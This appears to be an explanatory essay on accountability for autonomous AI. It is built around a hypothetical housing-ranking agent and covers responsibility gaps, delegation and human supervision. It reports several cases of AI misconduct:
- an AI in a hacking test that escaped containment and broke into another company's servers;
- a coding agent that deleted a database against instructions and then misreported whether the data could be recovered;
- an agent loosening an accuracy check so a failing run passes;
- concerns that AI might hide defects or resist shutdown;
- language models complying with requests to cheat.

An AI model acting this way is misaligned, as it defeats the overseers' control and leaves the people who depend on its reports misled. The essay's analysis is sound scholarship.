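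Bovens describes four ways in which a forum can deal with many hands. It can hold the organisation itself to account, hold its most senior official to account, treat every member as answerable for what the organisation did, or judge each person by her own contribution. Judging individual contributions is the fairest but requires the most investigation. All four depend on the forum having authority over the people involved. The city council can summon its own department head, but it can't summon an engineer at the model company unless a law or a contract gives it that power.

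Nissenbaum's next barrier is the habit of treating bugs as a natural hazard of software. This excuse has become more plausible because no statistical system is always right. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that is 94% accurate. If the housing agent handled 94% of its ninety files correctly, it would get five or six wrong every night. The vendor could tell a family who complained that the system was performing as promised, and could call any rise in the error rate a bug. But somebody, who can be asked why, decided that 94% was good enough for people with nowhere to sleep. The overall rate also does not distinguish errors that a simple test would have caught, such as the missing-page fault, from errors that nobody knows how to prevent.

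People also blame the computer, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting. DeBardeleben (2026) gives a recent example in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*. In July 2026, an AI system that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped its test environment through an unknown vulnerability and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No one individually directed its roughly 17,600 actions, but OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced attacks, made it less likely to refuse them, and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben argues that saying the model "went rogue" misplaces accountability, because the system was still pursuing its assigned task.

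The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Technology companies claim strong rights over their software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does. The housing vendor could refuse to show the council's auditor how its ranking works because it is a trade secret, and its contract could state that the city relies on the rankings at its own risk. The city would then have to explain a system it is not allowed to examine. It could remove this barrier by refusing to sign the contract, although a small city may struggle to find a vendor with better terms.

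Cooper and colleagues think the barriers come from how companies make and sell software, not from software itself. They point out that many computer scientists treated discrimination by algorithms as a failure they should correct, and developed training methods to reduce it, when they could have dismissed it as an inevitable bug. In ten years, people may blame carelessness for errors they now blame on bad luck.

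### Could the machine give the account?

The people in the chain may be hard to identify, but the agent that produced the ranking is always available. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) ask what it would take for software agents to account for their own conduct and demand the same of others. They adopt a common division of accountability into three phases: the actor provides information, the forum and the actor debate it, and the forum reaches a judgement that may include sanctions.

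The housing agent could contribute a lot to the first two phases. It could list the records it consulted, explain the ranking to each applicant in their own language and answer follow-up questions at any hour. Agents could also question each other. If the ranking agent had been required to ask the letter-reading agent why it had marked a file incomplete, it might have learned that the missing page was a tenancy form the city already held, and the family would have kept its place.

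An account is useful only if it is accurate. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Jason Lemkin used an AI coding agent from the company Replit. Despite instructions to leave the live data alone, the agent wiped a database with records of more than 1,200 executives. When Lemkin asked whether he could recover the data, the agent replied that restoring an earlier version would not work, but he then recovered the data himself. Medsker and Virmani say that the agent lied, but a false answer doesn't show an intention to deceive, since language models can also produce confident guesses. In both cases, a forum can't rely on the agent's own account. Medsker and Virmani recommend logs that record each action as it happens. These show what an agent did, but to learn why it ranked a family low, investigators would still have to change facts in the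 file and run the agent again.

The judgement phase is harder. DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares a scientist and an AI agent that each loosen an accuracy check so that a failing simulation will finish. The scientist knows that this could end her career, and that risk can influence her before she acts. The agent has no career to lose, and although engineers can retrain it or switch it off afterwards, the institutional consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. He calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry", and he thinks neither training a model to behave well nor making its owner liable would remove it.

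Cranefield and Oren expect that a rational software agent would put more effort into goals for which it is accountable, to avoid sanctions. This could work if its designers made sanctions count against its goals. Suppose the vendor gives the housing agent a penalty for every complaint the council upholds. The agent can reduce the penalty by ranking more carefully, but also by writing refusal letters that discourage people from complaining. DeBardeleben similarly worries that AI systems given a strong interest in their own survival might hide defects or resist being shut down. Human officials hide mistakes too, so a good forum checks what they say.

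Engineers can build a sanction for an AI system if a sanction only has to change what the system does. But if it has to be a loss for whoever receives it, current systems probably can't be sanctioned, since there is little evidence that anything is good or bad for them. How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake. Many of the caseworker's mistakes come from having eighty seconds per file, and she would still have too little time if she feared discipline. Deterrence is more useful when she is tempted to favor someone, such as a relative on the list.

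DeBardeleben's practical advice is that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one that approves and audits it. This doesn't require machines to fear anything. The city could have a different system check a sample of the rankings and have people who did not build either system review the disagreements.

### Nowhere to complain

A truthful and detailed account doesn't help the mother if nobody gives it to her. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, including 46 research papers. The rest were mostly technical and policy documents. They looked for the parts of a system that control an agent's actions and allow people to question or repair them.

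| What the document made clearly visible | Documents out of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the system controls the agent's use of tools | 40 |
| Records for monitoring what the agent did | 37 |
| Points at which someone can stop it | 6 |
| Independent checks on its results | 4 |
| Ways to undo or repair its actions | 2 |
| Ways to challenge its actions | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the sample isn't representative, and they stress that companies may have controls they don't describe in public. Researchers describing a new coding agent also have little reason to mention a complaints office. The figures are better evidence of what designers write about than of what deployers do, although people outside an organisation can't use a complaints procedure they don't know exists.

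An operator may have a complete record of an action while the person it affected has no notice of it, no reference number and no way to get it corrected. The mother may learn from her letter only that her application was unsuccessful. To challenge the decision, she needs to know that software ranked her file, which office is responsible, and how to reach someone with the power to change the result. She also needs a quick answer, because she needs a room in January and winning her case in April would be too late.

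Individual complaints are also limited because each family sees only its own file. The mother might think she was unlucky, and she cannot know that forty other families' files were missing a page. Somebody with access to all the files has to look for the pattern, and the city owes an explanation to everyone the fault put at risk, including those who never complained.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

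A forum might investigate thoroughly and find that nobody did anything wrong. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would make such findings common.

He starts with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. If you use a candle normally and burn your house down, you are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. You know what to expect from the operating instructions, written or implied, and that gives you control. But a machine that changes its own rules as it learns can do things that no manual could specify.

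One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. In another, a robot pet discovers that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. In each case the manufacturer can say that the machine learned the behaviour after it left the factory. The general argument runs as follows:

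1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew, or could have known, the relevant facts.
2. Designers and deployers lack this control and knowledge over some of what a learning system does.
3. The system itself can't bear responsibility.
4. Nobody else is responsible either.
5. So for some harms that learning systems cause, no one is responsible.

Matthias thinks that society won't give up such machines and so must deal with the responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007, but concluded that armies should not use them. He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. If an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong people, the programmer may have warned that this could happen, and the commander didn't choose the target. Nobody can punish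 the weapon, because it can't suffer.

The first premise has wide support. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era* (2022) reports that many scholars consider control a key condition of responsibility. Critics have mostly disputed the other premises or denied that the conclusion is new or worrying.

### How much foresight is enough?

We often blame people for harms they could not have predicted in detail. A zookeeper who leaves a tiger's cage open doesn't know whom the tiger will attack, but he knows that it might attack someone. The lift company couldn't have predicted that this executive would be stranded that day, but any engineer knows that a lift can keep someone waiting. A rule that sends a car to every caller within five minutes would have prevented the executive from being stranded.

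People are reckless if they knowingly take an unjustified risk, and negligent if they should have noticed the risk but didn't. A city that switches on a housing agent without first testing it on old files is at least negligent. Eggert, whose work on autonomous weapons and cars raised the puzzle of rights without duties, worries that this approach can underestimate how independently such systems act. Sparrow also stressed that their actions originate in them. This independence reduces the deployer's control over each decision, but it also gives the deployer a reason to be more careful about switching the system on, because letting a system do irreversible things is harder to justify when its behavior is less predictable.

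Negligence still can't explain every case. Sometimes everyone takes reasonable care and the system does harm that nobody had reason to expect, as when the first models trained on insecure code became broadly hostile. The philosopher Peter Königs has challenged defenders of the argument to say more precisely when responsibility gaps arise. This is hard partly because people can no longer excuse a harm as unexpected once researchers have published the behavior that causes it.

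The harm from a failure can also be out of proportion to the blame anyone deserves for it. Suppose a manager at the vendor skipped an afternoon of testing that would have revealed the missing-page fault. She deserves blame for skipping it, but perhaps not as much as the harm to forty families over the winter would seem to call for. Institutions have always faced such mismatches, but software shared by many cities makes them larger.

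Matthias also infers too quickly that if no one is to blame, no one is responsible in any sense. He describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its makers designed it to miss as few cancers as possible, so it will tell some healthy people that they are ill. Matthias thinks that the programmer can't justly be held responsible for these false alarms, since he did the best he could. Matthias may be right that the programmer isn't to blame. But the programmer chose to accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed cancers, so he can still answer for the harm by explaining that choice to a patient or a health authority.

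### Other candidates for responsibility

Daniel Tigard, a philosopher who denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, questions the third premise. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible set of practices that can extend to machines. People already correct AI systems and make demands of them, which is part of what we do when we hold a person responsible. But the mother probably wants more from the city than an assurance that engineers have corrected the software. If she wants someone to recognise that she was wronged and to regret it, holding the agent responsible in this way won't give her that.

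An organisation is often a better candidate for responsibility. On List and Pettit's conditions, a company can be morally responsible even when none of its staff is. Suppose the vendor's help desk received three complaints about missing pages but couldn't change the software, while its engineers could have fixed the fault in an hour but never heard about the complaints. The company had both the knowledge and the control, though no individual had both, and it could have arranged for the complaints to reach the engineers.

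This reply is weaker when one organisation has the knowledge and another has the control. If the city received the complaints but only the vendor could fix the fault, perhaps no single group had both. A city and its supplier don't usually form one agent, because they have separate aims and no shared way of making decisions. However, they can be at fault for never agreeing who would report problems to whom.

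Someone could also accept responsibility in advance. Eggert considers a proposal that whoever uses an autonomous system should commit to answering for the harm it does. She asks whether accepting responsibility could be a duty, and whether others could enforce it. For the housing office, it plausibly is a duty, since applicants in an emergency can't choose a different city government with better terms. A signed commitment gives them someone to question and seek compensation from. It can't make the signatory guilty of something she could not have prevented, just as parents who pay for a window their child broke don't become guilty of breaking it.

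### Is the gap new?

Matthias himself gives an example of a gap that doesn't involve learning. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. A sandstorm blocks the view, radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, add that bureaucracies and companies can also produce harms for which no individual is culpable, but think AI makes the problem worse because it is opaque and hard to predict.

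Königs goes further and asks why we should worry about responsibility gaps even if they exist, since accidents without a culprit are a normal part of life and we can give people reasons to be careful without blaming anyone. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that a gap is enough to rule out a technology. But the harm to the families differs from the loss of a Mars vehicle because the city would save money by replacing caseworkers, who could be blamed for bad decisions, with a system that can't be. If the city also made no arrangements for answering complaints, the families could reasonably object that it had chosen to leave them with nobody to turn to.

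### Closing one gap can leave others open

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that the debate goes wrong partly because "responsibility" means several things. They distinguish four gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame, given what she intended, knew or controlled | Everyone involved has a good excuse for the missing-page fault |
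| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | The caseworker can't tell the mother why she approved the list |
| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain their decisions to a forum | The council asks about the ranking, but only the vendor's engineers understand it |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | The vendor's staff work on speed and assume that the city is checking who loses out |

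The gaps affect one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that if people can regularly escape blame, they will have less incentive to be careful, so a culpability gap can widen the gap in active responsibility. A clumsy attempt to close the culpability gap could also widen the gap in moral accountability. For example, if the vendor dismisses the first engineer who admits a mistake, her colleagues may stop discussing theirs.

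They criticise people who declare the problem unsolvable, deny that it exists, or think a single technical or legal tool will solve it. Software that explains its rankings would help the caseworker answer the mother, but only if the caseworker has time to read the explanation. It would not let the council examine the vendor's design choices. A law that guarantees compensation would help the families, but the vendor might treat the payments as a cost of doing business and never discuss what its software is for.

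Their own proposal is meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its conduct be traceable to a person who understands it. In the housing office, the ranking would have to change when a family's need changed and stay the same when only the paperwork changed. At least one named person would have to understand both how the ranking works and her part in it. This would narrow all four gaps, because such a person can explain the system, notice its faults and be blamed if she ignores them. But it wouldn't eliminate culpability gaps, since an informed, careful person can still be surprised.

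### What people can settle in advance

The city might want to write into its contract who will be at fault if the agent turns away the wrong families. It can't, because fault depends on facts that nobody has yet. Suppose the missing-page fault harms the same forty families in each of these cases:

- The vendor knew about the fault and told nobody.
- The vendor warned the city, which ignored the warning.
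- The caseworker noticed the pattern and had time to report it, but didn't bother.
- Everyone tested the system carefully, and the fault appeared only after an update to a city database that no one had reason to connect with the agent.

The vendor is to blame in the first case, the city in the second, the caseworker at least partly in the third, and nobody in the fourth. A clause that made the vendor "at fault" for all errors might be enforceable as a promise to pay, but it would be false in the other three cases.

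The parties can settle beforehand who will investigate, who must keep records and who will pay. Eggert points out that a duty to compensate doesn't require moral responsibility. It can rest on having caused the harm, having benefited from an injustice or belonging to a community that shares the cost. Punishment, however, is fair only if the person punished was culpable. Cranefield and Oren cite a list of four remedies for failures in public services: correcting the error, compensating the victim, preventing a recurrence and sanctioning those responsible. Only the last requires a culprit, so the city could promise the other three when it switches the agent on.

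Cooper and colleagues favour making whoever is best placed to prevent a harm strictly liable for it, which means they must pay for the harm without proof of fault. Suppose the agent wrongly turns away twenty families a winter and each receives $3,000 in compensation, for a total of $60,000. Further testing would cost the vendor $20,000 and prevent half the errors. If the vendor pays the compensation, it has a financial reason to test, because testing would reduce that bill by $30,000. If the city pays, the vendor has no such reason unless its contract requires testing.

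Splitting the bill equally would remove the vendor's financial incentive to prevent errors, because it would spend $20,000 to save only $15,000. The city might be able to prevent other errors by giving caseworkers more time, but paying only half the bill would weaken its incentive to do so. The parties could solve this by agreeing beforehand who pays for each kind of error, as long as an investigator can tell the kinds apart.

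Paying compensation also does not settle whether a vendor is to blame. A vendor has done nothing wrong if it pays for an accident it could not have prevented, but if it concealed a known fault, it still deserves blame after paying.

### Less harm or more redress

Many people who disagree about the responsibility gap share the assumption that using an autonomous system is permissible only if someone can be held to account. Eggert calls this the "Accountability Condition". She agrees that putting wrongs right has value and that this can be a reason not to delegate harmful decisions, but it may conflict with preventing harm. She asks whether we should prefer a world with more harm, in which victims can get redress and wrongdoers can be punished, to a world with less harm and nobody to answer for it.

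Part of this conflict is about how to count harm. Suppose that overworked caseworkers would wrongly turn away sixty families in a winter and the agent only forty, but that families can appeal only against a caseworker's decision. If half of the sixty appeal successfully and quickly get a room, this might undo 80% of the harm to those thirty families. The remaining harm is then equivalent to thirty-six families spending the winter without a room (the thirty who get no remedy, plus a fifth of the other thirty), which is less than the harm under the agent. If only a quarter succeed, the remaining harm is equivalent to forty-eight families, and the agent does better. A city that compared only the number of wrongful refusals would favor the agent in both cases.

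Accountability can also reduce future errors, because a forum that investigates mistakes can find out what caused them. If investigations cut the caseworkers' errors by 10% a year while the agent's stayed the same, the caseworkers would make fewer errors than the agent by the fifth year, and fewer in total over ten years. This comparison favors the caseworkers, though, because it assumes the agent wouldn't improve, and engineers can learn from its errors even if nobody is accountable for them.

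The conflict is clearest when the harm is death, because no redress can undo it. If autonomous cars killed forty people where human drivers would have killed sixty, insisting on human drivers would result in twenty more deaths so that the victims' families could have someone to blame. Eggert thinks this preference would be "fetishistic", since redress matters only because people's rights matter, and preventing violations of those rights should come first. This argument is persuasive, at least when the difference in harm is large. As with the rescue centre, anyone who might be a victim has reason to prefer the lower risk.

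However, Eggert notes that some of the people killed by autonomous cars would have survived among human drivers. A policy that saves twenty lives overall can therefore lead to the death of someone who would otherwise have been safe, and her family has a strong claim to an explanation and support from those who adopted it. The carmaker and the government can meet that claim without abandoning the policy, by investigating the crash, answering the family's questions and paying compensation even if nobody was at fault.

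The housing office has even less reason to choose between lower error rates and redress. It could keep the agent and let a caseworker with enough time reconsider any refusal within a day. That would use up some of the staff time the agent was bought to save, so the city would have to decide how much of that time to give to families whose cases the agent gets wrong.

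## How delegation affects the people who delegate and supervise

Appeals and investigations depend on officials who give the agent honest instructions and caseworkers who notice when it goes wrong. Delegation can change how both behave. An official may use the agent to get a result she would be ashamed to ask for, and a caseworker who supervises it may stop reading the files.

### Cheating through a machine

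In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one US cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Psychologists have used versions of this task in hundreds of studies, and cheating in it predicts dishonesty elsewhere, such as fare-dodging.

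The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | about 95% |
| A program with explicit rules | Chose the number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A program with training examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | about 50% |
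| A program with a general goal | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment with 801 people, those offered a program could choose to report for themselves instead. About half delegated, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment.

In Köbis and colleagues' explanation of the pattern, most people want the extra money but also want to think of themselves as honest. Writing the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" makes them spell out the lie. If they turn a dial towards profit instead, they state only an aim and the program works out which rolls to misreport, so they get the money without having asked for a false report.

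This explanation fits the order of the results, but some evidence doesn't support it. People who wrote explicit rules had no such cover, yet they cheated more than people who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected. The researchers had predicted that more people would delegate when they could give vague instructions, but this didn't happen. Questions about guilt and other moral emotions produced no clear pattern.

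Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a participant who set it at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time, close to the observed 15%. Some participants may have been careless or unsure what the middle positions did. The result held when the researchers relabelled the dial and when they analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories. But random settings would have inflated those numbers too, so these checks don't show how many people meant to cheat.

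A vague goal can do harm whether or not anyone means it to. The city would never write "rank people with addictions last", but it might tell the housing agent to maximise the share of tenancies that last a year. If the agent ranked those applicants last, officials would get an easier caseload without having asked for it. Köbis and colleagues mention a real rent-setting program that was marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department sued its maker in 2024.

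### Agents that do as they are told

People usually instruct language models in ordinary sentences, as they would a human assistant. In another experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions for a human agent and for a chatbot. Participants described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some dishonesty, with no reliable difference between those for the human and those for the chatbot.

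The human and AI agents differed much more in how often they complied with requests to cheat. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 people and paid them for each report that matched what the instruction writer wanted. Even so, about half of those asked to cheat fully on the die rolls refused. In a later test of four language models, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of such requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98%.

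A study of tax evasion found a similar contrast. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that a 35% tax on it would go to the Red Cross. The 695 participants included in the analysis wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of their income on average and machines to declare 82.9%, a small but statistically reliable difference. The models carried out roughly 60% of requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating.

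The researchers also tried adding warnings. In the die-roll task, every model except GPT-4 still mostly complied after a general reminder about fairness. In the tax task, the same reminder at the end of the user's message made every model except Llama 3.3 mostly honest. The most effective warning in both tasks was an explicit ban on the particular lie, also placed at the end of the user's message. But a user who wants to cheat won't add the ban, and a company can't foresee every lie that needs one. In the die-roll task, the three newer models still mostly complied when the ban was in the system prompt instead.

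All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. No independent team appears to have published a replication. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) cites the findings in support of a theoretical model but doesn't repeat the experiments. The participants were Americans playing for small sums, with no colleagues to collude with or report them. The human agents stood to lose at most a dollar by refusing. An employee who refuses her manager's request to falsify a form might lose her job, so people at work may comply more often than these agents did.

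Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* concerns a game in which a group has to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Programming an agent in advance may help in this game because people commit to contributing before they are tempted to leave it to others. This suggests that the form of the instruction matters. A city could require its officials to write down whom a goal is likely to disadvantage before they give it to the agent. Köbis and colleagues recommend letting people choose not to delegate, or making that the default. In both language-model studies, 74% of the people who had written instructions said they would rather do such a task themselves in future.

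### Whether delegators escape blame

The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury uses "moral outsourcing" to describe shifting responsibility for ethical decisions onto something else, often an algorithm. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Accountability*, warns that opaque AI systems offer powerful people "a virtually bulletproof accountability shield". Whether these systems actually protect them from blame depends partly on how other people assign it.

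Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested this on 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles and then decided whether to let their own answers or a delegate's determine another person's pay. The delegate was another participant in one group and, in the other, an algorithm programmed to match the participants' accuracy. The person affected could then raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

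After a bad outcome, people who had delegated to the algorithm received €0.44 more on average than people who had relied on their own answers (*p* = 0.041). For people who had delegated to a human, the difference was only €0.10, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.559). Feier and colleagues conclude that machines can help people avoid punishment.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a significant effect in one group and an insignificant one in the other don't show that the groups differ. We can estimate from the published averages and *p*-values that the difference is about €0.35, with a standard error of about €0.27. A gap at least this large would occur about one time in five if the type of delegate made no difference. Participants didn't seem to be delegating to avoid blame either. They delegated to the algorithm 56% of the time and to a human 46% of the time,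 but the difference was not significant.

Other experiments suggest that people readily blame machines. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study in the US, Japan and Germany, found that people hold AI systems morally responsible and blamed a human-robot team about as much as a team of two humans. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) asked 628 people about harms to which a human and a machine had each contributed independently. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm. But in one of the three studies, the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other.

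If blame works that way, a company could benefit from getting the public to blame its software. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blame an AI system more when they think it has a mind, and warned that AI systems could become scapegoats. A vendor that gives its housing agent a name and calls it a colleague might therefore be criticized less when the agent wrongly turns away a family.

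People who delegate may also lose little goodwill. In the games reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants were about as generous when a partner had chosen to hand a decision to a language model as when the model had taken over at random.

### Objections to machines making moral decisions

People may object to such decisions beforehand even if they don't punish anyone for them afterwards. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies on driving, parole, medicine and war. In the driving study, 242 people from the US and Canada considered who should make life-and-death decisions in a new car. On a five-point acceptability scale, they rated a human driver 4.33 on average and a computer program 2.80.

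Participants in the driving study didn't learn whether the human or the program would kill fewer people, so they may have assumed that the program was more dangerous. But participants in the medical and military studies still objected even when the machine's decision had turned out well. Bigman and Gray attribute this objection partly to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. In interviews reported in *‘That’s just weird’*, several experts also doubted that self-driving cars should make such decisions, because the cars lack empathy or a moral compass. These objections resemble Eggert's argument about moral receptiveness, but a survey can't show whether she is right.

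Emphasising the machine's expertise reduced the objection only when its advantage was made very clear, and describing it as more able to feel made no difference. Limiting the machine to advising a human who made the final decision also reduced the objection. An institution can therefore make an AI system more acceptable by promising that a person will make the final decision, even if that person has no time to consider it.

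### What control requires of a supervisor

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend meaningful human control as a way to narrow responsibility gaps. The idea comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics wanted more than a soldier pressing a button when software prompted him. Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven proposed its two conditions, called tracking and tracing. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) try to turn these conditions into advice for engineers.

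Tracking means responding to relevant human reasons, which the people and the software can do together. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. Tracing leads back to at least one person who understands both the system and what is morally at stake.

Suppose a mother mentions on the third page of her letter to the housing office that her violent ex-husband has found her address, and the agent overlooks it. If the caseworker reads the letter and moves the family up the list, the office as a whole still responds to the danger. If she approves the agent's list without reading the letter, her approval adds nothing. The city could measure how much her review adds by planting a few files with known errors in the nightly list and counting how many she corrects.

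To satisfy the tracing condition herself, the caseworker would have to know what the agent tends to miss and what happens to a family whose low rank she approves. But the condition requires only one suitable person, who could be the head of the department or an engineer at the vendor, so an office could meet it even if the caseworker understands nothing about the agent. Conversely, a caseworker might understand the agent perfectly and still have only eighty seconds per file.

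Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues address this problem by requiring that a person's responsibility match her ability and authority to control the system. The caseworker has the authority, because she can reject any result, but she lacks the time to use it. The city could give her more time or stop holding her responsible for files she doesn't have time to read.

They also recommend defining the situations in which a system may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds. The city might decide that a person must handle every case involving violence at home. That rule would protect families who report the violence by ticking a box on the form, but not the mother in this example, because the agent missed the sentence that would have triggered the rule.

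### How well people catch machine errors

Even a supervisor with enough time may not notice the machine's mistakes. Psychologists call the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking it "automation bias". In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid were more likely to miss events it did not point out. They also followed its wrong recommendations when reliable instruments contradicted them.

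Expertise helps but doesn't remove the problem. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time with correct suggestions and 46% with wrong ones, so they still erred in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. Correct suggestions presumably improved accuracy, so wrong ones don't account for all of the difference between the two conditions.

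People can also trust machines too little. Feier and colleagues cite experiments in which some participants preferred a human's judgment even after watching an algorithm do better. A caseworker who distrusted the agent might overturn good rankings, so frequent corrections don't prove that supervision is working.

If reading a file properly takes eight minutes, the caseworker in the housing office can read only fifteen of the ninety in her two hours. If she picks files at random, she will catch about one of the five or six mistakes that a 94% accurate agent makes each night, even if she has no bias and recognises every mistake she sees. She would catch more if the agent marked the files it was unsure about, provided that most of its mistakes were in those files.

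Improving the agent makes supervision harder, because mistakes become rarer and the caseworker has less reason to expect one. The families may still be better off. A 94% accurate agent with a supervisor who catches four out of five mistakes leaves about 1.1 mistakes a night, while a 99% accurate agent with no effective supervision leaves 0.9. But with the more accurate agent, the caseworker's name would still be on every decision, even though she wasn't effectively supervising them.

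### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in the caseworker's position a "moral crumple zone". When an automated system fails, the human operator takes the blame despite having had little control over the system. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

Many people have seen the death of Elaine Herzberg as an example of how delegation affects the people who supervise. In March 2018, she was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a self-driving Uber test car traveling at 39 miles an hour hit and killed her. According to Ethics Unwrapped, the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone.

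The car had detected something in the road but could not identify it. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence, quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, explains that the software switched between "vehicle" and "other" until two and a half seconds before the impact, when it settled on "bicycle". It predicted that a bicycle would travel along the road, not across it, and detected the coming collision only about a second beforehand. At 39 miles an hour, a car covers about 44 metres in two and a half seconds, and under full braking on a dry road it can stop in roughly half that distance. The car could therefore have stopped in time if Uber had programmed it to brake whenever it could not identify what was ahead.

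The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber had programmed the car to wait one second after detecting an emergency, and it had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. It had also reduced the staff in each test car from two people to one, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown whether drivers were watching the road.

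The board found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

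Elish's idea only partly fits this case. Vasquez was the only person convicted, although the company had made her the last safeguard and then failed to check that she was doing the job. But she had some control, since the board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The public also directed some of its anger elsewhere. Feier and colleagues report that people in Arizona attacked self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with Herzberg's death.

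### Supervisors who accepted the job

Vasquez deserves some blame, as a critic of Elish could point out, because she agreed to watch the road, was paid to do it and didn't. But her blame doesn't reduce Uber's, just as a guard who falls asleep doesn't excuse a manager who left the vault open. People may not reason this way, since participants in the study by Meier and colleagues blamed one party less when they blamed the other more. Punishing a supervisor can therefore benefit the company even when she deserves the punishment.

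Agreeing to supervise also doesn't make someone responsible for failing to do what no supervisor could do. Almost anyone's attention will drift after hours in a car that nearly always drives well, and a company that depends on constant attention should plan for lapses. A driver who looked away for a moment is therefore easier to excuse than one who chose to stream a show. A useful test is whether a conscientious person with the same time and information would have prevented the harm. A conscientious driver probably would have prevented the crash in Tempe. But even a conscientious caseworker in the housing office could have read only fifteen of the ninety files, so the caseworker is a clearer example of a moral crumple zone than Vasquez.

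The caseworker still bears some blame. When she approves a file, she indicates that she has reviewed it. If she knows she hasn't, she is helping the city claim a human check that doesn't exist. She should at least tell her manager, and if he orders her to keep clicking, most of the blame is his. The city could make honesty easier by adding a "not reviewed" button, which would also let the council see how many families lost a room without anyone reading their file.

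## Who answers for an autonomous system in law

The mother who spent January in her car can't sue the housing agent, because the law treats it as somebody's software. It also has no money to pay damages. She needs a person or an organisation to sue and a legal ground, and what she must prove depends on the ground. The judge may have to decide whose act the ranking was, but won't need to decide whether the software is an agent in the philosophical sense.

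### What a claimant has to prove

| Ground | What she must prove | The difficulty with an autonomous system |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed her a duty of care and was careless, and this caused a kind of harm that the law compensates | The defendant can say that nobody could have foreseen what the system did |
| Product liability | A product was defective and the defect caused injury or damage | Courts are still deciding when software is a product, and a system that is right 94% of the time isn't obviously defective |
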